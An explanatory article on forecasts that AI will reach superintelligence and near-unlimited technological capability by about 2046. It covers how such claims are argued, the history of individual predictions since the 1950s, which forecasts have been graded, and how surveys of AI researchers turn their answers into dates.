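# Forecasts of near-unlimited AI capability within twenty years: how they are argued and how they have fared

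## What the twenty-year claim says

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Some researchers, company leaders and forecasters predict that AI will exceed people at almost every kind of thinking within about twenty years, and will then make it possible to build almost any technology that physics permits. Counted from December 2026, the deadline is the end of 2046.

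The core of the idea dates from the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Such machines could go on to improve themselves, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Sceptics hold the idea's age against it. The economist John Quiggin looked back at a 2005 book by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil and found nearly all of today's claims already in it. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, chose the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". Whether that complaint is fair depends on what was supposed to happen by when, and the claim as people usually put it makes this hard to settle, because it packs three predictions into one:

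1. AI reaches human level at cognitive work.
2. AI goes on from human level to superintelligence, far beyond the best human minds.
3. Superintelligence yields near-unlimited technological power.

Each of the three predictions needs its own date and rests on different evidence. The evidence for human-level AI is mostly the measured performance of existing systems. The move from there to superintelligence depends on how much AI can speed up AI research and how quickly that research gets harder. Near-unlimited technology also depends on laboratories, factories and materials, so a person can accept the first two predictions and still doubt the third.

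Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gave one reason for doubt in an interview, Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He said that even an extraordinarily intelligent new system would resemble a brilliant new graduate, lacking the experience, relationships and tacit knowledge that senior jobs demand. He estimated that it would take between six months and twenty years to perform at senior level, depending on the job, and the upper end of that range is as long as the entire forecast period.

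### How the dates run together

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a magazine profile that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-level AI, within two to three years. The profile also included his motto, "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else", as Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) recounts. He gave no date for solving "everything else", but a reader who sees the two statements together can easily apply the two-to-three-year forecast to both.

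When Hassabis dates the consequences of AGI, he gives them a separate period. In an April 2026 podcast, which The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* summarises, he saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. He expected a change ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution to follow, "unfolding over a decade". Together, the two periods run to about 2041. That is within the twenty-year window, though ten years after the date for AGI, and even ten industrial revolutions might fall well short of everything physics allows. Kurzweil also dates the events separately. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian press report, he expects human-level AI in 2029, a merger of human and machine intelligence in 2045, and nanotechnology that remakes bodies and brains in the 2040s and 2050s, partly after the twenty-year window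 ends in 2046.

Other statements leave no gap between the arrival of superintelligence and the progress expected from it. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote in a November 2026 post, "Superintelligence is arriving", and added that AI could soon be "the greatest contributor of progress across nearly every field" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*). The post joins a claim about what machines can do to a claim about what the world will get from them. Rafizadeh's newspaper column, *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, goes further. It says that AI could "in principle" make a century of human advances in a matter of years or less, and the next sentence reports that some lab leaders find early superintelligence plausible within a few years. Together, the two sentences turn a near date for the machine into a near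 date for the century of progress, and only the words "in principle" allow for everything that would have to happen in between.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes of the "near magical technological powers" that superintelligence can unlock, but he introduces them with "suppose" and gives no date.

### The milestones and a test for each

AGI is AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work, but definitions differ widely, even within one company. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines it as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Hassabis means a system with every cognitive capability that humans have, including the ability to found a new theory of physics or a new genre of art. Marcus (2026) quotes the passage at length in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*.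 Hassabis proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915, a test that almost no human could pass. A system could therefore be AGI by his colleagues' definition and still be years from meeting his.

The group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". If an employer would still get better or cheaper work from a person on even one task, HLMI has not arrived. The forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* reports that a nearly identical question about the "full automation of labour" drew predicted dates more than sixty years later.

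Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because the definition is based on effects, a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. Convergence Analysis also distinguishes the capability, which might exist in a laboratory, from the transformation, which requires wide adoption. Forecasters should specify which of the two they are dating. Ord offers a practical test, which is whether scientific and technological progress runs at least twice as fast as before. His own definition also requires that the systems be able to take over the world.

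Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues give it the most exact test of the five. On virtually any problem, a superintelligence must reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work only on that problem for ten years, and must do so in a tenth of the time or less. The test limits the experts to 2010 technology because a group with later tools might first build a superintelligence and then let it solve the problem.

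Technological maturity is the precise form of "near-unlimited capability". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as the stage at which a civilisation's productivity and its command of nature come "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". One test, taken from Bostrom's examples, is whether the civilisation can settle space on a large scale with self-replicating probes. The maximum is whatever is feasible "in the fullness of time", so the definition sets no date for reaching it, and the laws of physics still limit what is possible.

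The last two milestones are further apart than they may seem. A system could pass the test for superintelligence before anyone had built a single new factory. In a long report on the routes to superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues warn that it would not be omnipotent and would not necessarily lead to a cure for ageing, the uploading of human brains or matter-shaping nanobots.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

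AI now outperforms the best humans in parts of mathematics and software but does worse than ordinary people at some other things. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with its model Claude. The proof was still unverified when Common Dreams reported that the claim had prompted Wang's post. Genewein and colleagues list other feats of the year: a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that let a local user gain extra privileges. The essay *Is This the Singularity?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models wrote 80% of the company's new code in May. But Hassabis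 named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved in April, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) in Tom's Guide. In January he judged robotics to be "way off" human physical skill. Ord added in July that AI had yet to invent a new branch of mathematics, and the autumn's work on the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem addressed questions that humans had posed. People already disagree about whether AI meets the loosest definitions of AGI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would like people to agree that it has, while Hassabis says "absolutely not". HLMI, superintelligence and technological maturity are still forecasts.

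### How to read a forecast

A good timeline spreads probability over the years. Here is an invented one for the arrival of AGI:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 28% | 28% |
| 2032–2036 | 20% | 48% |
| 2037–2041 | 12% | 60% |
| 2042–2046 | 8% | 68% |
| After 2046, or never | 32% | 100% |

The median is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, which here is 2037. The mode is the most likely date, which here lies somewhere in 2027–2031. It is earlier than the median because the probability declines slowly into the far future. One journalist could report that this forecaster expects AGI "around 2029" and another "in 2037", and both would be describing the same belief. The forecaster also gives a 72% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2031.

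This confusion has affected a famous forecast. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI. In November 2025 they added a note to the web page saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later.

A forecast's range matters as much as its median. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from roughly three years to more than a hundred. If the interval leaves equal chances on either side, he gives about a 10% chance each to arrival before mid-2029 and arrival after 2126. Ord's own summary, "we don't know", describes this forecast better than "transformative AI in 2038" would.

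The table covers only human-level AI. Suppose the same forecaster gives a 70% chance that superintelligence exists by the end of 2046 if AGI does, and a 25% chance that technological maturity does if superintelligence does. The chance of the whole twenty-year claim is then

0.68 × 0.70 × 0.25 ≈ 0.12.

So a person can consistently think that AGI by 2046 is quite likely and that near-unlimited technology by 2046 is quite unlikely. But multiplying the probabilities gives a reliable answer only if the two later factors are estimated well. Each is conditional on the earlier step having already happened, with AI working on the next one, so someone who expects AI to help enormously will put both near 100%. Most of the disagreement about the full claim is about these two factors, which a date for AGI doesn't settle.

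Many forecasts are also conditional on nothing slowing development. Genewein and colleagues reason this way about effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If hardware performance per dollar grows 1.5 times a year, spending 2.5 times and algorithmic efficiency 3 times, effective compute grows 11.25 times a year. They round this down to 10, which gives a factor of ten billion over a decade. That figure assumes the trends hold, so a forecast of what will actually happen also needs an estimate of how likely they are to hold.

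Suppose the invented table's 68% chance of AGI by 2046 applies only if no war, treaty or chip shortage intervenes. If such an interruption has a 25% chance of happening, and AGI by 2046 would still have a 40% chance if it did, the overall chance is 0.75 × 68% + 0.25 × 40% = 61%, seven points lower than the conditional forecast. Conditional forecasts are also harder to check, because when the date passes without AGI, the forecaster can nearly always find something that slowed development. The condition therefore needs as exact a definition as the milestone.

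Some forecasts give no probability. According to experts cited in a November 2026 headline, superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year" (Croxton 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* reports that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told a conference that it could be a year to eighteen months away. If 2028 ends without superintelligence, neither statement will have been wrong, because "may" and "could" are compatible with any outcome. Ord counts forecasting "could" instead of "will" among the most common errors in the field.

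"By 2046" has the same defect. If it means that AGI is certain by then, it is wrong if the year ends without AGI, but few of the people who say it would accept that reading. No outcome could prove it wrong if it means only that AGI is possible by then. The Brier score, a standard way to score a forecast, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. It requires a probability, which "by 2046" alone does not give. At 68%, the invented forecaster scores 0.10 if AGI comes by the end of 2046 and 0.46 if it does not. A rival who said 20% scores 0.64 if it comes and 0.04 if it does not.

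Some twenty-year claims include probabilities. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. This is only a lower bound, consistent with a belief of either 15% or 90%. That was enough for his argument that the possibility deserved attention, but it allows only a weak test in 2036. A full probability distribution allows a better and earlier test. The forecaster in the table gives 28% by the end of 2031, which anyone can score fifteen years before the final deadline.

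## Predictions by individuals since the 1950s

In the first decades of this debate, people named a year or a number of years, usually with a few sentences of reasons, and hardly anyone gave a probability. Later writers repeated the dates without the reasons. The original texts are more varied than their reputation suggests, and the dates of some of the best-known predictions have still not passed.

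### Simon, Good and Minsky

Herbert Simon (1965), an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote in *The shape of automation for men and management* that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This sentence is the stock example of a failed AI forecast. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early predictions for Open Philanthropy, dates it to a 1960 paper, so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985. Machines could do at most a small part of human work in either year.

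Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything as strong as HLMI, because Simon's next sentence lists work that people would keep: jobs in rough surroundings, driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem-solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face. But Simon was applying the principle of comparative advantage, by which work goes to whoever is *relatively* better at it, so people could keep some jobs even if machines were able to do everything. His list therefore doesn't limit what he expected machines to be able to do, though it does mean that he was not promising machines cheaper than people at every task, as HLMI requires.

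Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, found that the paper's economic predictions about how people and machines would divide the work of 1985 "hold up remarkably well". Its technological predictions were wrong. Simon made a similar mistake in 1957, when he predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov forty years later, in 1997, as recorded in *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an online list of such failures.

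I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion", gave more dates than Simon and better reasons. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the cost, and a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor, after which medicine and other sciences would "make giant strides every month". He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He estimated the cost at 10 to the power 8.7, about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, based on the human cortex having some ten billion neurons with perhaps a hundred branches each.

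Muehlhauser collected Good's other dates. In 1959 Good predicted twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1965 he called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the century. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Between 1959 and 1970 his central date moved about fifteen years later, and his last range ended in 2004. The 1962 essay also describes an outcome Good thought less likely, in which machine intelligence has a ceiling. His description of that outcome fits the chatbots of 2023 fairly well. He wrote that we would have to settle for machines that search huge stores of information, translate languages, and write music and poetry at great speed, most of it "uninspired by gifted human standards".

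Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". "A generation" is vague, but he was wrong on any ordinary reading of it. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him making a more extreme prediction, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. That quotation should be disregarded. Minsky denied having said it, and a colleague who had spent time with the reporter said the article described demonstrations that never took place. Muehlhauser adds that the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

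### Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg

The next generation of forecasters based their dates on computer hardware. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. His definition covered a superhumanly intelligent computer, a computer network that "wakes up", people so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman, and people with biologically improved brains. The first three depended largely on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades.

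In 1993, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Another writer, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge specified that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023 and the prediction failed, but the wider range has four years left. Vinge also described what failure would look like, which is rare in this literature. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful machines that never woke up. That hasn't happened either. He was very uncertain about the human brain's computing power, however. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, but some suspected that the machines of the day fell short by a factor of ten billion.

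Ray Kurzweil has kept the same two forecast dates for decades. He first gave 2029 in 1999, and 2045 goes back at least to his 2005 book, according to Mediafax. His description of the 2029 milestone has changed. In one version, he predicted that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029", meaning that a judge who converses with it by text cannot tell it from a person. In recent interviews, the milestone is AGI. A program might pass the test and still be unable to do most jobs, so the two milestones could easily be reached years apart.

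Kurzweil bases his forecast on the falling price of computing. On the radio programme Science Friday, he said that computing power per dollar had followed a straight line on a logarithmic graph for 81 years, through relays, transistors and integrated circuits. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a magazine article reprinted in a Croatian newspaper, reports that in 1999 Kurzweil tied AGI to a machine capable of a trillion operations per second. Speed alone can't be the whole argument, because an American supercomputer had already reached that speed in 1996. The argument is weakest in linking speed to intelligence, and a smooth curve for speed doesn't support that link.

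Kurzweil's 2029 date for AGI looks far better now than when he chose it. Experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 thought AGI was a hundred years away, according to the podcast network TWiT. In a recent podcast, quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, Kurzweil expected systems in 2026 to "remind us of AGI" without convincing people, and thought convincing ones might come in 2027 or 2028. He says that 86% of his 147 earlier predictions were accurate, but he graded them himself. For 2045 he predicts a millionfold expansion of human intelligence, aided by nanorobots in the brain, and the success of chatbots is very little evidence for that.

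Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, put his forecast in the form that the others lack. In a blog post at the end of 2011 he repeated an earlier prediction for human-level AGI, a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, barring something like a nuclear war. In a log-normal distribution the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the probability rises quickly and then tails off slowly into late dates. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that logarithm, then

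mode = exp(μ − σ²), median = exp(μ), mean = exp(μ + σ²/2).

Counted from the start of 2012, the mode is 13 years and the mean is 16. These give σ ≈ 0.37 and a median of about 15 years, with roughly a 10% chance of a date after 2036. Legg's 2011 curve therefore reaches 50% at about the present. It is too early to judge his forecast, but few others that old could still prove correct.

Legg has said that reading Kurzweil helped persuade him, and that he expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially. Muehlhauser (2016), in a companion report on timelines, suspects that extrapolations by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec also influenced many other experts. Several people who agree on the late 2020s may therefore be partly repeating one calculation.

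### Is AI always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint where someone had given a range, and measured how far ahead it was. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 (34%) were 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise does not help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

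Armstrong and Sotala had expected predictions of AGI to be unreliable. People develop good judgment when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right, which nobody who predicts AGI can do. Arguments from hardware also assume that AI needs only steady work, but it may need new insights, which people can't schedule. Their example of an insight that nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has since been found with AI's help.

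The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Both authors accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by occupation:

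| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". People who are trying to build AGI or who write about the future for a living make twenty-year predictions most often. Among other AI researchers, only about one prediction in four falls in that band.

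AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version of the same collection, with 65 predictions left after duplicates and survey results were removed. It supports part of the complaint. The predicted time until AI barely changed with the year of the prediction (correlation 0.13), so the expected date did recede as time passed. Muehlhauser estimates that it slipped by about one year per calendar year. He suggests that people with no real idea choose something between ten and fifty years, because a shorter forecast sounds rash and a longer one sounds overconfident. The same pattern can also arise without bias or bad faith. Someone who gives AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, and learns nothing new about when it will come, will always have a median forecast twenty years away.

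The evidence does not support the mocking claim that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths because they hope it will save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected AI to take.

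The AI pioneers who published dates were as overoptimistic as people say. All six predictions from before 1980 in the AI Impacts data put AI less than thirty years away. Thirty years is the median for the whole collection, so chance alone would produce that result only 1.6% of the time. But six predictions are too few to represent the field. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists in or near the field when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Only 27% said within twenty years, and 42% said more than fifty. Muehlhauser found that most early papers gave no date, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued in 1961 that tasks such as translation might need a different type of computer.

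The optimism also stopped for about two decades. Muehlhauser counts only three published individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. This scarcity is evidence against the claim that forecasters have always put AI twenty years away. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that captured a specialist's rules for one narrow job. John McCarthy, who had started the Stanford AI project in the 1960s, was saying by 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that human-level AI would take between five and 500 years.

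Some predicted dates have not changed. Quiggin complains that Kurzweil's claims are old, but Kurzweil's date for human-level AI has stayed the same. It was 24 years away in 2005 and is about three years away now. Orf's November 2026 headline, which put the singularity within nineteen years, used Kurzweil's date of 2045, once forty years away, rather than a new forecast of about twenty years.

### What the best-known people say now

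The heads of the leading companies have stopped talking about twenty years. Most of these dates come from a May 2026 report by the broadcaster NDTV:

| Person | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | AGI | 2026, as Kurzweil reports it |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI "better than humans at almost everything" | Not much after 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Superintelligence | 2028 (said in February 2026) |
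| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI | 2029 or 2030 (May 2026); within two to three years (October 2026) |

The four forecasts differ more in the milestone they predict than in the year. Altman's 2028 date is for superintelligence, while Hassabis expects only AGI at about that time or a little later. This difference may be smaller than it appears, because NDTV, in its account of Altman's speech, treats superintelligence and "true AGI" as the same thing. Hassabis gives the latest date of the four and uses the most demanding definition of AGI.

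Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI on human feedback, has made one of the few forecasts of near-unlimited AI capability. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would be capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that collects all of a star's energy output, and a 40% chance by 2040. He described the numbers as rough. They are for when AI would be able to build the sphere, and construction would take further time.

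Several well-known researchers expect a longer wait. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has put human-level AI about a decade away. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a similar estimate in October 2025, because AI agents still could not learn continually on the job. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the technology chief of an AI testing company, told NDTV that today's model designs can't reproduce some realistic human behaviour, and that the supply of original human data is shrinking as generated text spreads. A ten-year forecast is longer than the three years others expect, but it still falls well within the twenty-year claim.

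In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus, probably the field's best-known critic, offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would manage no more than two of five tasks by the end of 2029. The tasks were to follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk did not accept. AI now looks much more likely to manage the last two than it did in 2022, and cooking looks like the task it is most likely to fail. Marcus's forecast is better than most of those in the table because two people who disagree about AGI could still agree on who had won.

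### Predictions whose date has passed

The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) checks prominent predictions against dated evidence. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven cases, four as misses and one as a hit. Because the site deliberately picks the "loudest" claims, its individual cases are more useful than its score, which doesn't measure how well AI forecasters do in general.

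**Musk, for 2025.** In 2024 Musk said that if AGI means "smarter than the smartest human", it was "probably next year, within two years". AI Forecast Ledger rightly grades the 2025 version as a miss. At the end of that year, AI beat the best people at some tasks but failed at others that most adults can do. "Within two years" gave him until some time in 2026, and that version has also fared badly, since Hassabis still found basic abilities missing in April.

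The reporting of this remark also shows one way AI comes to seem always imminent. In May 2026, NDTV quoted it and correctly dated it to 2024, but wrote at the top of the page that Musk expected AGI "possibly within the next two years", which turned a forecast that had nearly expired into a new one for 2028.

In March 2025 Amodei said of a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we will be there in three to six months", and added that AI might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months. The first deadline passed in September 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger calls the prediction a miss. He was right about the direction, at a time when many programmers thought the idea absurd. But even at his own company, Anthropic, which builds some of the best coding models and has every reason to use them, the share was 80% in May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction.

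Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as another miss. Altman hedged with "may," but as a statement of what he expected, the forecast was early.

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The advice was bad: the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. The prediction is harder to score, because Hinton was talking about how well machines would read scans, while AI Forecast Ledger tests whether radiologists lost their jobs. Simon made the point in 1960 that specialists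 can keep their jobs even when machines outperform them at their central task.

**Yudkowsky and Christiano on mathematics.** The only forecast that came true was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI Forecast Ledger credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who took the more optimistic side of a bet with Christiano. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold standard that July, with 35 points out of 42. Yudkowsky had put the probability at "at least 16%", and Christiano at about 8%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were roughly 0.71 and 0.85, so Yudkowsky did better but both did badly. Both underestimated the speed of progress by more than most of the people in the failed cases overestimated it.

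The failed predictions are mostly about what AI would do in offices, hospitals and companies, while the correct one is about a test that a machine can take alone in an afternoon.

### Sales talk and inside knowledge

Altman, Amodei, Musk and Hassabis run companies that need enormous sums of money, and predicting that AGI is near helps them raise it. That is a good reason to discount their predictions, but it's hard to know by how much. AI Impacts offers a rough measure by comparing public statements with the answers similar people gave in surveys, where they have little to gain from a bold claim. In about half of the comparisons, the surveys gave dates about a decade later, and in the rest there was little difference. AI Impacts attributes the gap to people volunteering their more surprising views, an effect that would also apply to professors with no financial stake.

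Commercial interest also does not explain why forecasters differ. Kurzweil settled on 2029 long before he worked for Google. Hassabis has much the same incentives as Altman but gives a later date for a lesser milestone. Sceptics' reputations, too, depend on being right.

Insiders see unreleased models and internal results. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews makes the case for listening to them. He knew several people who staked their careers on AI years before it was fashionable, including Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Matthews thought it was a poor bet at the time and now thinks he was badly wrong. But they were betting that AI would become hugely important, and they could be right about that without being good at predicting dates. Amodei's forecast about code is a better test of whether insiders can predict dates. He was predicting the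 use of his own company's product over a few months, with more information than almost anyone else, and his date was still too early. If inside knowledge didn't give him an accurate date there, it's hard to see why it would for superintelligence in 2028, let alone for whatever comes after it.

Among predictions made since 2000 in the AI Impacts data, the median predicted date is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers may know more, or people who think AGI is near may be more likely to work on it. The data are consistent with either explanation, and both are probably partly true.

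### How the dates moved in 2025 and 2026

One person's predicted date is weak evidence, but changes in that person's predictions show how they interpret new developments. Following one person also avoids mistaking a change in who is answering for a change in opinion, which can happen with averages.

Most forecasters who had given dates for AGI more than once moved them closer in 2023 and 2024, after the release of ChatGPT. In 2025 most of them pushed their dates back, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, their colleague Nikola Jurkovic, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and Amodei. Benjamin Todd, who writes on careers and AI, was a rare exception and moved his closer. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and every other forecaster in this group who revised their dates moved them closer.

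Hassabis fits the pattern. He earlier forecast five to ten years, a prediction that AI Forecast Ledger still lists as pending. By May 2026 he expected a shorter wait, and by October a shorter one still. The wait he predicts has shrunk by more than the time that has passed, contrary to the old complaint that predicted dates keep receding.

Forecasters who revise their dates at the same time are probably reacting to the same few model releases and to each other, so ten revisions in one direction are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. A forecaster who has already taken the evidence into account shouldn't be able to guess which way the next revision will go, and one who confidently expects to have an earlier date by next spring should move it now. The swings of 2025 and 2026 suggest that many people's dates depend heavily on the last six months of progress. Several forecasters have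 also changed their definitions of AGI, which may account for some of the movement.

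## Surveys of AI researchers

People often publish a date for human-level AI because the subject excites or alarms them. A survey also gets answers from researchers who would never have volunteered one, and those answers can be very different. Respondents to Donald Michie's 1972 poll, published in 1973, were far more cautious than Good or Minsky. Their median answer fell between 1992 and 2022, and those who expected to wait more than fifty years were right. The poll's percentages count respondents, so they don't show whether those who expected success within twenty years were certain of it or only leaning that way.

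Later surveys asked for probabilities. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. They defined it fairly loosely, as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A short version of the paper appeared in 2014. The best-known survey date still falls in the 2040s.

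### From three answers to a date

That date comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022 it contacted about 4,271 authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 answered. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and 2,778 people answered. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and 2,052 people replied. It then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

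Respondents to the HLMI question are told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption" and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Half of them, chosen at random, estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person therefore supplies three points on a curve that rises from 0% towards 100%.

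Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe how they turned the three points into a full curve for the 2023 survey. They used the gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, under which the chance that HLMI arrives within t years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ u^(k−1) e^(−u) du, with u running from 0 to t/θ.

k sets the curve's shape, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. For each respondent, a computer searches for the k and θ that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the curve.

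An invented respondent, A, gives 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. These were the median answers in 2023 among people who were asked to give years. The best-fitting curve, with k ≈ 1.6 and θ ≈ 15.5 years, closely matches A's answers, putting the chance at 9.4% after 5 years, 50.3% after 20 and 89.5% after 50. It also gives probabilities that A did not state, such as 24% after 10 years.

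B, who has to give probabilities, also gives the median answers, which are 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. The best-fitting curve (k ≈ 1.3, θ ≈ 40 years) gives 13%, 27% and 51%. The fit is looser because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points.

The last step is to average everyone's probabilities year by year. With only A and B, it looks like this:

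| Years after the survey | A's curve | B's curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 13% | 18% |
| 20 | 50% | 27% | 39% |
| 27 | 65% | 36% | 50% |
| 40 | 82% | 51% | 66% |

The average reaches 50% after about 27 years, or in 2050 for a survey taken in 2023. Grace and colleagues averaged 1,714 people's answers in the same way, weighting the two forms of the question equally, and got 2047.

A and B are the typical answers of two random halves of one group, though they are about twenty years apart. In the full 2023 data, people asked for years put a 50% chance at 17 years (2040), and people asked for probabilities put it at 34 (2057). The date of 2047 is a compromise between the two. Perhaps a question that mentions 40 years makes that seem an ordinary time to wait. Grace and colleagues have seen the effect in every survey and do not know which form of the question is more accurate.

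### Eight years of answers

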